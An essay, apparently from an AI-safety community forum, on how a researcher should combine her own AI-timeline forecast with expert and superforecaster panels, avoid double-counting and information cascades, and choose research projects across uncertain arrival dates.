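The researcher can also use past results to decide how much weight to give each group. Suppose she thinks that either the XPT's domain experts or its superforecasters have the right view of AI progress, and that each is equally likely to be right. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply those even odds by the ratio of the probabilities the groups gave to what happened. That ratio favours the domain experts by 2.3 to 1 on the MATH result, 3.5 to 1 on MMLU, 2.2 to 1 on QuALITY and 3.7 to 1 on Olympiad gold. The product of the four ratios is about 65 to 1, which would give the experts 98.5% of the weight.

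But multiplying the ratios assumes the four outcomes were independent, and rapid progress in language models was behind all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, only one ratio should count. The odds are then between about 2 and 4 to 1, and the experts get 68–79% of the weight. The truth is probably between full independence and a single surprise, but closer to a single surprise.

This changes the combined forecast on the tournament's open question about whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Weighting the domain experts' 9% and the superforecasters' 1% equally gives 5%. Treating the four outcomes as one surprise gives about 7%, and treating them as independent gives 8.9%.

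These weights should apply only to questions about AI capabilities, since the groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions the Forecasting Research Institute scored. The researcher also can't use them to choose between the domain experts and herself unless she wrote down her own probabilities for the same four outcomes in 2022.

With enough past results, a forecaster can skip Bayes' rule and calculate which weight would have worked best. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) fits the weight that a statistical model of Italian football should get when pooled with betting odds. Over 2,660 later matches, the model alone picked the right result 53.4% of the time and the betting market 54.8%. Pooling the two scored exactly the same as the market alone, apparently because the odds already reflected all the information in the model. An alignment researcher's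 model of AI progress might add just as little to a good panel's forecast, or it might add a lot, but nobody has thousands of AI outcomes to check against.

### Correcting a forecast instead of discounting it

If a group of forecasters has a known bias, it makes sense to correct their forecasts rather than ignore them, just as one would add three degrees to the reading of a thermometer that is always three degrees low. Suppose that AI milestones to which the panel gave about 15% have happened 30% of the time. The researcher can replace the panel's 15% with 30% before she pools it with her own forecast of 60%. With equal weights and linear pooling, she then gets 45% instead of 37.5%.

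Giving the panel less weight could also have produced 45%, but it would be the wrong adjustment on other questions. Suppose she gives a milestone a 10% chance and the panel gives it 15%. Discounting the panel would move her answer down towards 10%, although the panel's record suggests that even 15% is too low.

Correcting an expert forecast for bias takes a good deal of evidence, and the correction should cover only the kind of question on which the bias appeared. Moving all the ESPAI's 2016 milestone dates earlier would have worsened the experts' score, even though their dates for text and programming had been too late.

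The bias may also have ended, since forecasters can see their own scores and a panel that has underestimated AI for years may have started to allow for it. Suppose this panel has, and its new forecast of 30% is well calibrated. The old correction, from 15% to 30%, multiplied the odds by about 2.4. If the researcher applies it to the new forecast, she gets 51%, and pooling that with her own 60% gives about 56%, instead of the 45% she would get without the correction.

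There are examples of both mistakes so far. Hypermind's forecasters were too low on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and again a year later, so anyone who assumed they had corrected for their first error would have been wrong. Ajeya Cotra's upward correction to her time-horizon forecast, by contrast, looks too large so far.

If the researcher can't tell whether a bias persists, she can again average the forecasts for the two possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she gives a 50% chance that the panel's 15% should be 30% and a 50% chance that it is now right, her corrected forecast is 22.5%.

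### Counting the same opinion twice

All of this assumes that the researcher's 60% is her independent impression. Suppose she averages it with the panel's 15% and adopts the result, 37.5%, as her view. A month later she reads about the panel again and averages her new view with the same 15%, which brings her to 26%. A third reading brings her to 21%, and further repetitions would move her closer to complete deference, although she has learned nothing new from the panel since the first reading.

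A researcher can avoid counting the same evidence twice by keeping her independent impression separate from her all-things-considered belief. Lewis thinks the independent impression is usually more useful to share, because others can then do their own pooling. If ten colleagues have each already moved their forecasts halfway to a survey's result, and she averages those forecasts with the survey, the survey enters her average eleven times. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) notes that people who see one another's predictions give more similar answers, which can make the crowd less accurate. In the formula for correlated errors, sharing forecasts raises ρ.

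If she never wrote down her independent impression, she can try to estimate it from her current view. Suppose she now believes 45% and thinks that a third of the weight behind that figure came from the panel's 15%. Her own impression was then (45% − 15%/3) divided by 2/3, or 60%. This estimate depends on how accurately she remembers reaching her view, so writing the number down before looking at anyone else's is much better.

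If a researcher changes her model because of an expert's point about chip supply, her forecast and the expert's now both rely on that point. She should then give the expert's number less extra weight than she would have before the change.

### A short procedure

1. Write down an independent impression before looking at the panel's answer. Here it is 60%.
2. Correct the panel's forecast for any bias that has probably lasted. With an even chance that it has, 15% becomes 22.5%.
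3. Estimate how many independent forecasters the panel is worth. With ρ at 0.3 and the researcher counting as one, the panel gets 77% of the weight.
4. Pool the two numbers. Linear pooling gives 31% and log-odds pooling gives 30%.
5. Extremize only if the two sides have different evidence and it points the same way.
6. Record the result separately from the independent impression, and start again from the impression when new information arrives.

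The procedure needs four inputs that it can't supply: the correlation between experts' errors, the size of the researcher's own errors, the amount of evidence she shares with the panel, and the chance that an old bias persists. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) proves that a better formula wouldn't remove the need for such inputs. If the quality of the experts' information is unknown, no rule for pooling the forecasts of a very large group can guarantee a better worst case than always answering 50%, even if the experts' information is independent.

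She can at least vary the unknown inputs to see how much they matter. With linear pooling, a ρ of 0.1 and no remaining bias, her answer would be 19%. If ρ is 0.5 and the bias persists in full, it would be 40%.

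## Should research plans follow the same forecast as beliefs?

The researcher choosing between monitoring tools and a theory of goals now has two forecasts of whether AI will be able to do all the work of an AI company's researchers by the end of 2030. Her own reasoning gives 60%, and giving the expert panel its weight lowers that to about 31%. She still has to decide which number to tell her colleagues and which to use when she picks a project. Her plan may need a third set of numbers, because being unprepared would do more harm in some futures than in others.

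### Which number to share

*Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021) recommends keeping track of both one's independent impression and one's all-things-considered belief, and basing decisions on the latter. It also recommends being willing to report the independent impression even when experts disagree with it, and always saying which of the two one is reporting. MichaelA's own reasoning, for example, suggests that an unrecoverable dystopia may be more likely than human extinction. Few people who study such risks seem to agree, so he gives the idea less weight when he chooses what to work on, but he still tells people about it.

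Some readers doubted that anyone can keep the two apart for long. One suggested that people whose main contribution is their opinions should mostly study how things work and partly ignore what others believe, which would make their opinions less useful for their own decisions but more useful to everyone else. The forum's wiki entry *independent impression* notes that several writers arrived at the distinction independently, which suggests that people repeatedly encounter the problem it is meant to solve.

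### How a cascade starts

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described that problem, the information cascade, in 1992. Suppose 21 researchers say in turn whether a new training method will work on much larger models. Before anyone tests it, the odds are even. Each has run a private experiment that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

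1. The first researcher has only her own experiment, so she reports its result. Say it is "yes".
2. If the second researcher's experiment also says yes, he says yes. If it says no, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can suppose he goes with his own result.
3. If the first two both said yes and the third researcher's experiment says no, she has two results against one. The chance that the method works is 70%, so she says yes.
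4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have said yes whatever her experiment showed. He learns nothing from her answer and is in exactly the position she was in, so he says yes too, as does everyone after him.

The first two researchers are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their answers cancel out, and the next two people start again. The group therefore ends up agreeing on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, which is 9/(9 + 49). If all 21 had voted according to their own experiments, the majority would have been wrong less than 3% of the time. A newcomer who hears 21 people agree may feel almost certain, even though their agreement is only as strong as evidence from two opinions.

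Nobody in this story reasoned badly. The third researcher had a 70% chance of being right when she went along with the others, and would have had a 30% chance if she had followed her own experiment. Going along with them is best for her own accuracy but bad for the group's. She can avoid this conflict by reporting both her experiment and her conclusion.

Reporting probabilities would also help. The third researcher would say 70% if her experiment disagreed with the first two and 93% if it agreed, so the others could work out what she had found, but only if they knew how she reached her number. People who say "around 2030" in conversation rarely explain how much of that date came from a blog post their colleagues have also read.

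### Whom people defer to

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey that asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whose views on timelines they deferred to most, second most and third most. Anyone could answer, and 91 people did. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky formed a middle group. Weighting answers by rank changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

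Respondents named the big surveys of machine-learning researchers less often than Clarke had expected. He approved, because many of the researchers surveyed seemed to hold inconsistent views and because forecasting AGI isn't their job. Both are fair reasons to trust the surveys less, but neither shows that the people respondents did name were more accurate about dates decades away. There are also far fewer of those people than researchers in the surveys. If many people were taking their dates partly from Cotra, her 2022 revision to an earlier date could have moved all of their dates earlier too, and this might have looked like many separate changes of mind.

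Clarke also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together, because he thought their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who defers to all three may be consulting little more than one source. Clarke suspected that some people outside the main groups deferred to people inside them. If so, there was more deference than the answers showed.

The survey is now four years old, and its results are only a rough guide. Respondents volunteered, and they probably weren't typical even of forum users. They weren't asked how much weight they gave to anyone's views. They may also have differed on what counts as deferring, since it isn't clear how much of someone's argument you have to check before the view becomes your own. One reader thought many people would have been embarrassed to admit they had no view of their own, so the survey may have measured whom people claim to defer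 to rather than whom they actually defer to.

### The benefit of not agreeing too soon

A cascade hides evidence that people already have, and early agreement can also stop them from collecting more. Suppose an established method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. If the first laboratory to try the new method runs it ten times, it has about a 17% chance of getting four successes or fewer. If every other laboratory reads that result and stays with the old method, nobody will find out that the result was bad luck. If three laboratories each run the new method ten times before hearing from the others, the chance that all three get four successes or fewer is less than 0.5%.

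The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this effect with computer simulations in papers published in 2007 and 2010. His simulated scientists repeatedly chose whichever of two methods looked better, then updated their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they were connected to. Groups in which each scientist saw only two colleagues' results settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw everything, though they took longer. Stubborn initial opinions had a similar benefit. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, the group did badly because they kept using the worse method for too long.

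Zollman's real-world example was stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that the effect appears in only a small part of the range of cases the model can describe, mainly when the group is small and the two methods are hard to tell apart. In an online experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012), groups searched a map for the spot with the highest payoff, and the better-connected groups did better. AI alignment seems closer to Zollman's difficult cases, since the field is small and learning whether an approach works can take years. But the benefit in his simulations comes from people *trying* different things, so a group could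 get it by having some members work on approaches they consider unlikely to succeed, without anyone keeping an inaccurate forecast.

### Should anyone defer to superforecasters?

Concern for the group also came up in a 2026 online dispute about superforecasters. One participant argued that superforecasters' opinions on AI should have almost no influence on anyone else's. In his view, there are four good reasons to defer to people: they have a record of success on the subject, their profession selects strongly for true beliefs (as mathematics does), they regularly make correct arguments in conversation, or they are honest and much cleverer than you. He thought superforecasters met none of these conditions. They had badly underestimated AI benchmark results, and those he had met knew little about AI and mostly relied on points such as how rarely new technologies cause extinction. He added that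 when everyone constantly adjusts their opinions to match everyone else's, a group has fewer new ideas and people end up with opinions they can't explain clearly.

Others agreed. A former employee of a forecasting platform said that the professional forecasters he had questioned often didn't know the main arguments about AI risk and weren't interested in them. Another participant guessed that 30–60% of people working full-time on AI safety could qualify as superforecasters if they devoted enough time to it.

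The main reply was that AI's future depends on regulation and how fast companies adopt it, as well as on the technology, and that nobody has a proven record on all of these, so the combined view of many partly independent forecasters is probably better than one person's model. Its author accepted that the benchmark forecasts counted against superforecasters, but asked how much they should change anyone's mind on different questions. He also thought it partly circular to dismiss superforecasters' arguments because they conflict with one's own view of AI. The first participant admitted that he was relying on his own judgment, but said this was unavoidable when assessing anyone's arguments.

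"Almost no difference" seems too strong. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and that superforecasters did clearly worse only on a few closely related questions about AI capabilities. That is a good reason to ignore superforecasters on next year's mathematics scores, but a weaker reason to ignore them on how society will respond to AI. The choice between superforecasters and experts hardly matters for the date of AGI, because the LEAP panel's median superforecaster and median expert gave dates only three years apart. Someone who rejects the superforecasters' date as too late should have much the same complaint about the experts' date.

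Both sides of the disagreement thought people should argue from their own models. The reply suggested that people should then act at least partly on what others believe, which is close to MichaelA's advice.

### When the stakes matter more than the date

Even someone who knows exactly what she believes can't choose a plan from her probabilities alone. The researcher's original forecast gives a 25% chance that HLMI arrives by the end of 2028, before she can finish either project; a 60% chance that it arrives between 2029 and 2036, when only the tools would be ready; and a 15% chance that it arrives later. The 2023 survey implies roughly 10%, 20% and 70% for the same periods.

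She originally valued the tools at 1 and the theory at 3, which assumes that finished tools are equally useful whenever HLMI arrives. The tools might matter much more if HLMI arrives between 2029 and 2036, when few other safeguards would exist, than if it arrives after 2036, when other people would probably have built better ones. Or the theory might be worth far more than 3. The table gives each project's expected value under these assumptions.

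| Assumption | Tools, her forecast | Theory, her forecast | Tools, survey | Theory, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools worth 1, theory worth 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| Tools worth 8 if HLMI arrives in 2029–2036 | 4.95 | 0.45 | 2.30 | 2.10 |
| Theory worth 10 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 7.00 |

Her choice depends on whose forecast she uses only in the first row. In the second row, she should build the tools even if she fully accepts the survey, which means planning mainly for a period in which she thinks HLMI has only a 20% chance of arriving. In the third, she should work on the theory even if she ignores the survey. She should therefore check whether any plausible date would change her choice before she spends another month on her forecast.

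One campaigner for a pause in AI development argues more bluntly that a plan that changes with every new forecast was probably too fragile to begin with. She has seen people drop projects that would have produced results in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. Critics replied that some decisions do depend on dates, such as whether to start a doctorate, when donors should spend their money, and which politicians are worth persuading. Both views seem right, because a difference of two years in a forecast rarely matters, while a difference of twenty often does.

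### Working on the dangerous years

Many people in the AI safety community, including some who think later arrival dates are quite likely, plan their work mainly around early ones. They argue that an early arrival would be more dangerous and that fewer people would have prepared for it. It is also easier to prepare for, because the companies, technology and politicians involved would be much like today's. They also think work aimed at early dates will usually still be useful if AI takes longer than expected, whereas work aimed at late dates is useless if AI arrives before it is finished.

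Forethought tested this argument by comparing worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates have their own advantages. The community working on these problems has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight more years. Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote the note, each estimated how good the future would be if AI didn't take over. MacAskill's estimate was 54% higher for a 2035 date than for a 2027 one, and Taylor's was 29% higher, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power.

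On MacAskill's figures, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore focus on the 2027 world only if they could cut it by more than about 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, but donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars usefully in two years. Forethought tentatively favours dates ten or more years away for work on making the future better after a takeover has been avoided.

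These numbers are very uncertain. The two estimates of how good the future would be after a 2027 transition differ by a factor of nearly five, and MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. The useful part is the method, which multiplies how likely each date is by how much a particular person could achieve if that date is correct, so a researcher and a donor with identical forecasts can sensibly make different plans.

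### Spreading the work over many dates

Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at Oxford, thinks people focus too much on choosing between short and long timelines. In *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), he argues that expert disagreement should lead everyone to spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years away to more than a hundred, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), a summary of an interview with him.

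Such a wide range doesn't let people pick whichever date they like. Ord compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should start building lava barriers in case it comes later.

Ord also thinks people abandon slow projects too quickly. In the interview that Wiblin summarises, he reckons that the risk of AI doing the work first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half. That is a small loss if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work pointless, but Ord points out that avoiding this regret is not the same as doing the most good. His argument is sound if the tenfold advantage is real, though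 people who love their long projects are not the best judges of whether it is.

Ord wants the community as a whole to cover every plausible period, with individuals specialising in whatever suits them instead of each having to hedge. Suppose 100 researchers all give a 60% chance to an early date and 40% to a late one, and work for one date is useless if the other turns out to be right. If the value of the work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, then assigning everyone to the early date has an expected value of 6.0. Assigning 69 to the early date and 31 to the late one raises that to 7.2, even though the 31 still think the early date is more likely.

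A commenter on MichaelA's post proposed that people choose projects by their independent impressions, so that the spread of work would roughly match the spread of opinion. The commenter added that people would also understand their projects better and feel more motivated. MichaelA agreed with the last two points but not the first, because people differ in what they are good at. If Alice is much better suited to the problem Bob thinks matters most, and Bob to the one Alice thinks matters most, they may do best to swap. He preferred a deliberately planned portfolio of projects. The commenter replied that this requires someone to know what everyone else is doing, and suggested treating job offers and funding as a sign that a person with that knowledge had found a gap.

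Another weakness of the commenter's proposal is that choosing by independent impressions won't produce much variety if most people in the field take their dates from the same few forecasters. Funders are better placed to produce variety because they can see many projects at once.

### Scenarios and triggers

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, rather than planning around a single number. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether a situation is plausible, serious and hard to handle without preparation. Language models drafted most of the report under the researchers' direction, so readers should probably judge its advice by its reasons rather than by RAND's reputation.

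The advice includes deciding in advance which events should prompt people to reconsider. One trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If the recent trend in time horizons continues, AI could do this in spring 2027, at least at a 50% success rate. Another is AI automating more than half of AI research, which outsiders would find much harder to observe because AI companies hold most of the data.

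But they also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that people expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The significance of a milestone is hard to judge in advance. The two pieces of advice are compatible if people commit to holding a review when a trigger is met but leave the outcome open.

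Different decisions also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should take effect as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, and that security planning should be based on the earlier of the plausible dates. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, if governments have already built the systems to deliver it.

The researcher could use time horizons in the same way. If they reach a month of work by mid-2027, the faster trend is continuing and she has more reason to stay with the tools. If they haven't reached a month by the spring of 2028, growth has fallen behind even the older, slower trend, and she should reconsider the theory. She could also build the tools first and begin the theory in 2029 if HLMI still looks distant. On the survey's figures, the two-year delay would lower the theory's chance of being ready in time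 by only about four percentage points. This plan therefore does fairly well on either forecast, provided someone will fund both projects.

### Can "plan for the worst" excuse anything?

A researcher could dismiss every survey and every failed prediction on the grounds that early arrival would be so much worse. Sarma and colleagues themselves note that this argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. The harm from too much caution is also easy to miss, because nobody can count the research it prevented.

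The best reply is that a researcher should still multiply high stakes by their probability. In the second row of the table, the tools are worth eight times as much if HLMI arrives between 2029 and 2036. If the chance of HLMI by the end of 2028 stays at 10%, the tools are the better choice only while the chance for 2029–2036 is above 18%. The survey's 20% is barely above that, so a slightly later forecast would make the theory the better choice. She therefore still has to pay attention to evidence about when HLMI will arrive.

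But the reply works only if the multiplier stays fixed. If she raises it from 8 to 80 when a new survey weakens the case for her plan, the threshold drops from 18% to about 2%, and hardly any forecast could change her plan. She should write down the multiplier and her reasons for it before she looks at the next forecast, just as she does with her independent impression. She should also work out the worst that could happen if she rejects the other project. If HLMI arrives in 2045 and nobody has developed a theory of goals because everyone was preparing for 2030, the result could also be catastrophic.
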